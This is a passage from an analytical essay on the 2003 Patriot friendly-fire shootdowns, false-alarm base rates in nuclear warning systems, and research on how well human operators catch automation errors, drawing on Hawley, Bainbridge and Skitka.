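| Patriot battalion headquarters | Let the isolated battery operate so that it could protect troops | Did not narrow the missile criteria; may have assumed that IFF was enough |
| Land and air commands | Exchanged liaison officers | Did not coordinate the approach route with the Patriot positions |
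| Combined headquarters | Relied on IFF tests on the ground | Did not ensure checks during flight |

Nearly every level relied on IFF to make up for its own gaps. The battalion could accept a battery without a data link, and planners could send aircraft past Patriot batteries, because both expected friendly aircraft to identify themselves. Several safeguards that seemed separate therefore failed together when one transponder stopped responding.

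McCarthy points out that commanders knew the battery's equipment was late but let it operate alone anyway because they wanted it to protect the troops. That may have been defensible in the first days of an invasion, when they expected missile attacks. But nobody seems to have put tighter limits on when the battery could fire to compensate for the information it lacked.

McCarthy worked only from the published British and American reports, so some of the beliefs he attributes to the people involved are guesses. For example, he says only that it is "possible" the battalion thought IFF would be sufficient. The case is also an imperfect example of Leveson's argument that accidents can happen without any component failing, because a transponder almost certainly failed and the Board of Inquiry believed a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown.

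However, the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed "very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many earlier exercises, which strengthens McCarthy's argument. Commanders should have expected some friendly aircraft not to reply. It was dangerous to let the computer treat a missing reply as evidence of a missile, whatever had gone wrong in this Tornado.

### The F-18 and the order to get ready

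After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before it fired again. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode and had crews put the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two F-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion's command center, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a battery closer to the front, which Riggs identifies as Echo Battery, also reported a missile and concluded that it was being targeted.

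The tactical director, the officer supervising engagements at the command center, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director meant only that the battery should prepare to fire. But Echo Battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer already had a target that met its criteria. Only the standby setting was preventing it from firing. When the crew made the launchers ready, the system fired two missiles.

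The new safeguard had changed the effect of an order to bring the launchers to ready. In semi-automatic mode, the crew still had to authorize the shot after the launchers were ready. With the system in automatic mode and the launchers on standby, bringing them to ready allowed the system to fire without further authorization. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know that the battery was in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

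Other accounts support this sequence. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary, which said that the center had ordered the battery to "launch status" and that two missiles "were launched". Central Command also said that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status, but did not explain how. Ten months before it published these findings, Riggs's sources told him that the order had started an automated launch. The Washington Post's version, in which the center ordered the launch itself, may be a shortened account of these steps.

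Lieutenant Nathan White, the F-18's pilot, saw two white flashes through his night-vision equipment and tried to evade the missiles. They reached him in less than ten seconds.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair, since the board knew what the missile was about to hit and the director did not. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. The Army may have dropped the recommendation by then.

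### What was Patriot tracking?

According to Central Command, the operators mistook the F-18 for a missile. In his 2017 account, Hawley says instead that electromagnetic interference between radars had created a false track where there was nothing. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker near the target and destroys the target by hitting it. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile but detected the F-18 instead.

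Interference could produce such a track because a radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If a pulse from a neighboring radar arrives at the wrong moment, the computer may register it as an echo. Several false echoes in a suitable sequence could look like a moving object.

The evidence does not settle which version is right. Before the invasion, Riggs saw Patriot screens make both kinds of error. They sometimes showed friendly aircraft as missiles, but more often showed missiles that did not exist. On the night of the shootdown, according to his sources, the battalion's screens showed one ballistic missile and one unknown object. Another battery later saw the track of White's wingman change from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. Two tracks for two aircraft fit Central Command's version better than Hawley's, and Hawley himself had written in 2007 that Patriot misclassified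 the F-18. But none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not replay the engagement as they had replayed the Vincennes's tapes.

Riggs relied on unnamed soldiers, who were not always right. They told him that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, but the official investigations agree that it appeared as an anti-radiation missile. Riggs himself saw the false tracks before the war, so that part of his account is more reliable.

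The two batteries' agreement was poor evidence of a real missile. Both used the same type of radar and the same kind of software, so, as with the Soviet satellites in 1983, the second could not independently confirm what the first reported. If the radars were interfering with each other, adding another one nearby could even have made a false track more likely. Yet Central Command found that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

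### The battery that waited

Echo Battery's crew could have called up more data on the track, including whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs, the interceptors had launched before anyone checked that data.

Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, had more time. When White's wingman appeared on its screens as a ballistic missile, officers were ordered to launch but held their fire and examined the flight data. The wingman returned safely to the carrier. The next day, Echo Battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while its link to the command center was down. The crew had authority to fire on its own, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

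These crews made better decisions when they had a little more time or a recent reason to doubt the system. The Army could have given all of them reason to doubt it before the war. During Riggs's first weeks in Kuwait, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the battalion's operations center shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had almost shot down a Navy F-18. The Army later acknowledged in an internal report that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

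Riggs also saw a battalion officer writing daily reports about the problem, which the officer said he was sending to higher command. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so soldiers had to learn to tell them from real missiles while on duty.

### The F-16 that fired first

Between the two shootdowns, on 24 or 25 March (sources differ), an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery. He was flying an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf when his equipment warned him that a radar was targeting his aircraft. He fired an anti-radiation missile that disabled the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Nobody was hurt. Riggs, who was nearby, mistook the strike for an Iraqi mortar attack.

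Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the newspaper that the pilot had done the right thing and may have believed the radar was Iraqi. Coyle also suspected that Patriot's automated mode had locked onto the aircraft without an order. If so, the pilot was responding to the same kind of error that had killed the Tornado's crew. But the pilot made a similar mistake by treating an ambiguous signal in a war zone as an enemy attack.

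### How "trust the system" became doctrine

The Army's original instruction not to use automatic mode did not last. By 2003, according to Hawley, the Army's air defense culture emphasized "trusting the system without question". He traces the change to the 1991 Gulf War.

Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and Patriot's semi-automatic mode was too slow to deal with them. Crews switched to automatic mode and seemed to succeed. Some anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot did not shoot any down. Hawley writes that the Army came home overconfident and therefore relied on automatic mode more than the record justified.

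Patriot's record against Scuds was also weaker than the Army thought. The military and Raytheon claimed success rates of up to 80 percent, but GAO later found that Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, or about 9 percent, according to NBC News. Many of the successes that led the Army to trust Patriot may therefore not have happened.

Operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes mistook one type of object for another. New software did not fully correct this, and warnings about it did not reach the training courses or operating procedures. Crews could therefore still believe that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. The Army also shortened crew training and put less experienced people in key positions.

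The crews' training rewarded fast, correct routines. Hawley quotes an Army board that criticized "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. A crew could pass every test by following the recommendations on the screen, because the tests did not include cases in which the screen was wrong. The Ministry of Defence reported that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but the standard they had met did not prepare them for a false alarm.

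In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and fall reading the investigations, interviewing specialists and watching crews train. They concluded that the main causes were decisions designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, not carelessness by the operators.

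Hawley had a personal stake in this conclusion, which may have inclined him to see automation as the cause of any Patriot accident. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning about automatic mode, and air defense officials ignored his advice. One of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

The British Board and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. Coyle described a similar failure to act on test results. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), he said that joint tests since the early 1990s had revealed communications problems in telling friend from foe. The link between 1991 and the later doctrine is the step that depends most on Hawley, who observed it from inside the Army's research program.

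Excessive trust explains why the computer's misclassification of the Tornado and the silent transponder were enough to kill the aircraft's crew, though it does not explain why either error occurred. According to the British Board, waiting would probably have corrected the classification, and the Army had taught its Patriot crews not to wait.

### A "substantial success"

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board's task force studied Patriot's performance. The full report is classified, but in the public summary the task force called the missile defense "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The task force counted eight interceptions as certain and one as probable. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

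The task force acknowledged that these missiles were slower than many others and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had in 1991. But they had short ranges, and crews needed to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons.

"Nine of nine" is a good result for the missiles that Patriot engaged, but the count also leaves out missiles at which Patriot did not fire. A Central Command spokesperson said there were six, and that their predicted impact areas made interception unnecessary, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that a later Army report did not fully explain why Patriot had failed to engage several missiles.

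The same task force found serious faults in how the Army had used the system. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot fire units, each with its own radar and launchers. Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles in 30 days, which meant more than 4,000 friendly flights for each one. An operating method designed for heavy missile attacks suited these conditions poorly, because crews had far more opportunities to shoot down a friendly aircraft than to stop a missile, and even a very low error rate could kill someone.

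The task force was "puzzled" that the long-known problems with Mode 4 had never received enough support to be fixed permanently. It also found that air defense units could not share and combine their radar tracks in the way planners tended to assume. A battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone", and the one that shot down the Tornado was an extreme example. The task force recommended giving operators more control over engagements, among other measures.

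Hawley instead judged Patriot by the share of its engagements that killed friendly crews, which was two of the 11 by American batteries, or 18 percent. This figure is consistent with the task force's praise for the missile defense, because Patriot stopped the missiles it was sent to stop, but its method was designed with little regard for nearby aircraft. Patriot could have made its nine interceptions without causing the three deaths. The Tornado crew would probably have survived if the battery had used narrower criteria or waited a little longer, and it could have done either without ignoring a ballistic missile.

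After a Patriot battery shot down the F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that a crew often has too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. The order effectively ended Patriot's role in the war, though Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for it to stop.

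## How many false alarms should be expected when real attacks are rare?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and American Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 flights. The batteries made only 11 engagements, so 18 percent were wrong. The two rates differ because of the base rate, which is how often real threats occur among all the cases a system examines. Iraqi missiles were very rare compared with friendly aircraft, and nuclear attacks are rarer still.

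### Bayes' rule for an alarm

Suppose a warning system examines N cases, and a share p of them are real threats. The system raises an alarm for a share h of the real threats and a share f of the harmless cases. Real threats then produce N × p × h correct alarms, and harmless cases produce N × (1 − p) × f false ones. The chance that an alarm is real is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

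chance that an alarm is real = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

This is Bayes' rule. The share p is called the prior, because it is the chance of a real threat before the alarm. Dividing the correct alarms by the false ones gives a shorter version:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (h / f)

The ratio h / f measures how strong the evidence from an alarm is. Even with strong evidence, the odds of a real attack can still be low if they were low enough before the alarm.

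Patriot batteries encountered nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended and 41,000 friendly flights. They engaged all nine missiles, so h is 1. They also engaged two friendly flights, so f is 1/20,500 and h / f is 20,500. Multiplying 9/41,000 by 20,500 gives odds of 4.5 to 1, or nine correct engagements for every two wrong ones.

If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would have produced two wrong engagements out of 902, or 0.2 percent. With only nine missiles, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights, 22 times lower than its actual rate, to reduce the share of wrong engagements to 1 percent.

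These figures are less exact than they look, because flights are not identical, independent trials. Some aircraft never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". If each of the 60 fire units had seen every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and the error rate would be one in 1.2 million. But repeated observations of one aircraft are not independent either, since a Tornado with a dead transponder fails every IFF query.

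Hawley calculated the 18 percent from the engagements alone, which avoids the problem of counting flights. But it is based on only 11 cases, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 52 percent.

The record of engagements also leaves out false alarms that did not lead to a shot. On the day after the second shootdown, one battery's screen showed 15 probable aircraft as missiles, more than the nine missiles that Patriot engaged. A missile symbol on the screen was therefore much less reliable than that record suggests.

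### A hypothetical nuclear alarm

Nobody knows how likely a nuclear attack is, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 270 years. Suppose also that a satellite system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without an attack.

In 100 million days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the satellites would detect 990 of them. They would also give about 100,000 false alarms. Only about 1 percent of the alarms would correspond to real attacks, even though the system is right on 99.9 percent of days without an attack.

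If a radar has the same error rates as the satellites, and its errors are independent of theirs, it will also give a false alarm on only one in 1,000 of the days when they do. That leaves about 100 false double alarms, against 980 real ones (990 × 0.99), so a double alarm is 91 percent likely to be real. *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures* (Turner, 1969) made similar calculations for hypothetical combinations of warning systems.

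The result depends heavily on the assumption that satellite and radar false alarms are independent. The table shows how the result changes if some of the satellites' false alarms come from a common-mode failure that also triggers the radar.

| Share of false alarms from a common fault | False double alarms | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,100 | 47% |
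| 1 in 20 | 5,100 | 16% |
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 2% |

If just one false alarm in 100 comes from a fault that also affects the radar, the value of the radar's confirmation is roughly halved. If half of them do, the radar adds almost nothing. On 9 November 1979 the Pentagon's screens matched NORAD's because both were showing the same test data, so the match was no evidence of an attack.

A second sensor that detects nothing can be just as useful. In the example, if the satellites raise an alarm but a working radar detects nothing, the chance that the attack is real is only 1 in 10,000. Officers used this kind of evidence to reject the November 1979 alarm. But it is useful only if the second sensor could have detected an attack by then. The Soviet radars could not have done so in the first minutes of the 1983 alarm.

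### Why the same signal is more convincing in a crisis

Suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 per day. The satellites and their error rates are unchanged, but the chance that a single alarm is real rises from 1 percent to about 50 percent. If half of the false alarms come from a common fault, the crisis raises the chance that a double alarm is real from 2 percent to 66 percent.

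Officers can reasonably believe an alarm more readily when an attack is more likely. But in a crisis they may misjudge how likely an attack is, and they have no record of past attacks to check their estimate against. They could then think a false alarm is as likely as not to be real, even though they would dismiss the same alarm in an ordinary week.

American procedure seems to have given a crisis even more weight. Bruce Blair, quoted in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence, meaning general information about whether an attack was likely. Any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. A crisis and one false alarm could therefore produce the same assessment as two sensors that agreed.

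In the example, agreement from an independent radar multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, while the crisis multiplies them by about 100. Treating the two as equal would mean giving an alarm with an even chance of being false the label "high confidence", which was enough to bring in the president.

Blair also wrote that in a crisis NORAD would treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. A failed sensor would then add to the alarm just when officers most needed a working one to show whether missiles were coming.

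### How often did NORAD hold warning conferences?

Official figures show that possible threats rarely went further than the first telephone conference. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Navy lieutenant's thesis, reproduces NORAD's yearly counts.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
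| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The 1979 figures and the total of four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and 1980 match those in Hart and Goldwater's official report of October 1980. Over the seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats. Six reached the next level, and none concerned a real attack.

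The number of conferences on possible threats increased almost sixfold. Marsh attributes this to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the increase does not mean that the system became six times less reliable.

Marsh also treats the six threat assessment conferences as six false alarms, but they are a poor count of false alarms. Marsh writes that in each case the sensor sites had seen no launch, and at least two conferences do not fit that description. One concerned the real Soviet test launches of March 1980. The other followed the October 1979 report of a launch off Oregon, when a radar had registered a space object as a submarine missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. The count also omits the false alarm of 6 June 1980, which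 did not lead to a threat assessment conference.

The record after 1980 is less clear. Marsh reports no further false alarms, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that "the false events have not stopped". Marsh and GAO may have counted different things, since Marsh included only displays of missiles heading for territory the United States defended. NORAD has chosen not to release its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, according to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013).

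### From false alarms to the probability of war

Marsh used the counts to estimate the expected wait for an accidental war under two policies. If a president were willing to fire on a warning from one type of sensor, the wait could be as short as a year. She based this on six false alarms in six years, although her table covers seven years. If the president also waited for a second type of sensor to agree, two false alarms would have to occur within 27 minutes of each other. At one false alarm a year, the chance of that is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, which implies a wait of 19,467 years.

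The second figure holds only if the two types of sensor produce false alarms independently. If one false alarm in 100 came from a fault that affected both types, the wait would fall from 19,467 years to about 100. False alarms also come in clusters. A declassified briefing published by the National Security Archive lists the same NORAD computer configuration for all three false alarms of 1980, so they cannot be counted as three unrelated events.

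Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) reached a far more alarming result in *Accidental Nuclear War*. They combined a model of the steps from warning to launch with NORAD's data on false alarms. They concluded that if both superpowers adopted launch on warning during a lengthy crisis, there would be about a 50 percent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

The danger in this kind of model comes from alarms that staff cannot resolve before leaders must decide. Barrett and colleagues, who later used several of the same inputs, assumed that staff take an average of about 3.5 minutes to resolve a possible threat, and that resolution times follow an exponential distribution. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is then e^(−w/3.5).

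At the 1981 rate of 186 possible threats a year, a 30-day crisis would produce about 15. The model's central figure for leaders' decision time is 20.25 minutes in an attack on the United States by land-based missiles. Each alarm would have a 0.3 percent chance of remaining unresolved after that time, and the chance of at least one such alarm during the crisis would be about 5 percent. For submarine missiles, the central figure is 3.25 minutes, and at least one unresolved alarm would be almost certain. The result depends mostly on how much time leaders have and how many false alarms look like a submarine attack.

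Marsh criticized an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, who also co-wrote the 1986 article with Wallace, for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and for assuming that retaliation would be automatic if staff took too long to resolve one. The first criticism probably applies to the 1986 article too, to the extent that it uses the same conference counts. Barrett and colleagues describe the article's unresolved alarms more cautiously, as situations in which a leader might face great pressure to launch. Wallace and colleagues also did not estimate how often crises occur. If there were one crisis every 50 years, their 50 percent chance of a sufficiently severe false alarm during a crisis would mean a 1 percent chance per year.

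### The 2013 model

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the whole chain of events leading to a launch, including the chance of a crisis. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a launch. They treated false alarms as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate. They then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range.

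| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | The same counts |
| Chance that a leader who receives a false warning launches, in calm times | One third on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
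| The same chance in a crisis | One half on average | No cases |

The estimated annual probability of an accidental war averaged 2 percent, with a median of 0.9 percent. The middle 90 percent of the results ranged from 0.02 to 7 percent. Under the assumption that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

The two inputs about leaders are the weakest. Barrett and colleagues started by assuming that every probability of launching was equally likely, then updated that assumption using what leaders had done. With no cases, the average probability of launching is one half, and one case of a leader who did not launch lowers it only to one third. These values mostly reflect how little is known. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to specific results than to ranges and trends.

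They used the same method to estimate how often a threat assessment conference would become a missile attack conference. If n conferences have passed without this happening, the method puts the chance for the next one at 1/(n + 2) on average, so the estimated chance depends on which conferences are counted. Counting the six threat assessment conferences of 1977 to 1983 gives one in eight, while counting all 999 conferences on possible threats would give one in 1,001. But the 999 also occurred far more often, so both counts imply a missile attack conference about once every seven to nine years.

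More false alarms mean more chances of disaster, but each one that officers reject is also evidence that they reject false alarms reliably. The two effects nearly cancel in this method, so cutting the false alarm rate in the 2013 model did not reduce the estimated risk in proportion.

The assumption of a constant false alarm rate is another weakness. False alarms are more common early in the life of a new warning system, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), and NORAD brought its 427M computers online in the middle of the period when the false alarms were counted. Counts from those years may therefore overstate the rate for a mature system. The analysis also assumes that Russia's system had error rates similar to those of the American system, because Russian data were lacking.

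The effect of changing one input is more useful than the 2 percent figure. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimate would fall by about two thirds, from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, because leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm.

Martin Hellman, an engineer who has studied nuclear risk, estimated the chance of nuclear war from all causes at roughly 1 percent a year. This agrees with the median of the 2013 model but does not independently confirm it, since Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from him. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a later chapter for a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study, Hellman writes that a detailed analysis of this kind still requires significant further research.

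### What do decades without an accidental war show?

Barrett and colleagues checked their results against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, in which no accidental war took place. If the annual probability of accidental war is p, the chance of 37 years without one is (1 − p)^37. That chance is below 5 percent when p is above about 8 percent, so the record is a reason to reject estimates above that limit. Extending the record to 2026 lowers the limit only to about 6 percent.

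The record is weak evidence about smaller risks. The chance of getting through those 37 years without a war was 69 percent if the annual risk was 1 percent, and 99.6 percent if it was 0.01 percent. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should now favor the lower one by only about 1.4 to 1, even though it is a hundredth of the other. No year since 1975 included a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis, so those years are also weak evidence of how leaders would treat a false alarm during such a crisis.

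The record is also hard to interpret because only survivors can examine it. Imagine 1,000 worlds, each with a 5 percent annual risk of an accidental war that kills everyone. After 37 years, about 150 would remain, and their historians would find no such war in the past, just like historians in worlds with almost no risk. On this argument, historians cannot tell from a peaceful record which kind of world they live in.

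One reply is that people were much more likely to survive in the safer worlds, so the fact that anyone is alive is evidence of low risk. Philosophers disagree about whether to count one's own existence in this way. The problem is less severe for nuclear war than in the example, because many accidental wars would leave people to record them. The absence of a war from the record is weaker evidence that such wars are unlikely when fewer people would survive them.

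The same selection affects near misses, since somebody stopped every false alarm in the history books. An opinion article on the defense website Warrior Maven argues that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated, because officers had never convened a missile attack conference. This is good evidence that officers could reject false alarms in peacetime, but it does not refute Scott Sagan's point that the same alarms could have ended worse in a crisis.

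A count of near misses gives every alarm the same weight, so it is more informative to compare which independent safeguards were still working when people rejected each alarm. In November 1979, American officers could check the warning against working satellites and radars. In September 1983, the Soviet Union relied at first on its officers' judgment and on procedures that historians still cannot fully document.

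## Does a human operator catch the machine's mistakes?

In 1980 Harold Brown told President Carter that "human safeguards" would keep a computer error from leading to irretrievable action. The incidents from 1979 to 2003 give that claim mixed support.

| Case | Machine output | Operator's task | Time available | Independent evidence | If nobody acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | False: test data shown as a mass attack | Judge whether the attack was real | Minutes | Yes, from satellites and radars | No missile launch | Officers rejected it in under six minutes |
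| NORAD, June 1980 | False: random missile counts | The same | Minutes | Yes, from the same sensors | No missile launch | Officers rejected it, but bomber crews started engines |
| Oko, 1983 | False: five missile launches | Tell superiors whether to believe it | About 15 minutes before radar could help | None at first | The computer's warning probably still reached superiors; no launch | Petrov rejected it |
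| Vincennes, 1988 | Accurate: a climbing aircraft with a civilian IFF code | Identify the aircraft and decide whether to fire | About seven minutes | Yes, on the USS Sides, but it did not reach the captain | No shot | The crew misreported the data; 290 people died |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | False: an anti-radiation missile | Accept or reject the classification | One minute, or under ten seconds (sources differ) | None: no data link and no IFF reply | Unknown, because the operating mode is unclear | The crew accepted it; two people died |
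| Patriot and F-18, 2003 | False: a ballistic missile | Decide whether to ready the launchers | Seconds | None: the second battery used the same kind of radar | No shot while on standby; an automatic shot once ready | The crew accepted it; one person died |

Four of the six results fit the idea that operators need independent evidence to catch a machine's mistakes. NORAD's officers had such evidence and rejected the false attack warnings, while the Patriot crews accepted false missile reports without independent evidence. The other two results don't fit. Petrov rejected the warning without any independent evidence, and the Vincennes crew reported that the aircraft was descending even though their own consoles showed its height accurately.

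It also matters what happens if the operator does nothing. In the three nuclear cases, no missiles would have been launched, so an officer who froze would have had the same result as one who reasoned well. These cases are therefore weaker evidence that human judgment is reliable than Brown's claim suggests. In Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, an operator had to notice the error and intervene before the system fired.

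We cannot tell from six famous incidents how often operators catch the machine's errors, because people rarely write about routine catches. Experiments can measure the rate directly, but their tasks are simpler and the stakes are lower.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic explanation of why monitoring a machine is harder than it looks. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

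Her argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator gets the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails, both of which automation makes harder.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner, and has to take over after something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

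The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to intervene within seconds must decide with very little information.

Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers can add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is wrong.

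Designers often give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The operator cannot check each step in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the operator and the computer disagree, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's judgment.

The Army had drilled its Patriot crews in routines, yet in 2003 it expected them to recognize an error that the drills had never included. Bainbridge had described the same irony 20 years earlier, when she criticized employers for training operators to follow instructions and then relying on them to use their own intelligence.

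Bainbridge's argument also helps explain the successes. Petrov spent most of his working time adjusting Oko's software, so he had practice that ordinary monitoring does not give. NORAD's officers held more than four routine conferences a day in 1979, and Bainbridge observed that frequent alarms keep operators experienced. However, the officers' practice was one-sided, because they had dismissed thousands of harmless detections and had never seen a real attack.

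The Vincennes fits less well, since the machine was working and the crew had too much to do rather than too little.

Bainbridge suggested more practice, better simulators and displays that make failures obvious. She did not think a person could help with failures that develop within seconds. She thought these needed a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Air defense commanders cannot follow that advice so easily, because the threat of enemy missiles remains even if they don't build a system to stop them.

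### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished two opposite errors. Misuse, which includes automation bias, means relying on automation too much. Disuse means neglecting or switching off automation that would have helped, often because it has given too many false alarms.

Hawley wrote that the Patriot crews of 2003 misused automation, but he traced this misuse to the designers. They had automated functions without working out what the operators would still have to do, whether people could do it, or how the Army should train them. He also warned of the opposite error, in which operators trust the system too little and supervise it too closely. Those operators may be overwhelmed if an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once.

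Disuse can be hard to recognize where real threats are rare. In the previous section's hypothetical example, 99 percent of the satellite alarms were false. An officer who dismissed every alarm would be right 99 percent of the time but would also dismiss the warning of a real attack.

The crew of the Vincennes neglected accurate Aegis data on Flight 655's height and IFF, which is a kind of disuse. They did not overrule a correct identification, because Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents the case as algorithm aversion, a term for rejecting a machine's good advice that overlaps with disuse, but it wrongly states that Aegis identified the flight as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this.

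### How often do people follow a wrong prompt?

The best-known experiment on automation bias is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). The details below come from *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, which appears to describe the same experiment.

Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. With a joystick, they kept a moving target centered while watching a map and a set of gauges. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid was very reliable but sometimes wrong, and that the gauges and map were always right.

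Each participant encountered 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, did not respond to six, and for the other six gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid silent (6): events missed | 41% | 3% |
| Aid wrong (6): false instructions followed | 65% | Not applicable |
| Aid right (88): correct responses | 94% | 82% |
| All 100: correct responses | 88.7 | 83.7 |

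Aviation Today (2000) reports the same 41, 3 and 65 percent from the published article. Only one participant followed none of the six false instructions, and 23 percent followed all of them.

In the NASA report, participants with the aid scored higher overall than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled well and about six fewer on the 12 events on which it failed. According to the published abstract, participants without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the 12 failures. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious each error is. In air defense, a single wrong response to a false missile can outweigh many small improvements in routine monitoring.

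Participants thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82 percent of the time, when the real figure was 94 percent, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain these results. But those who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

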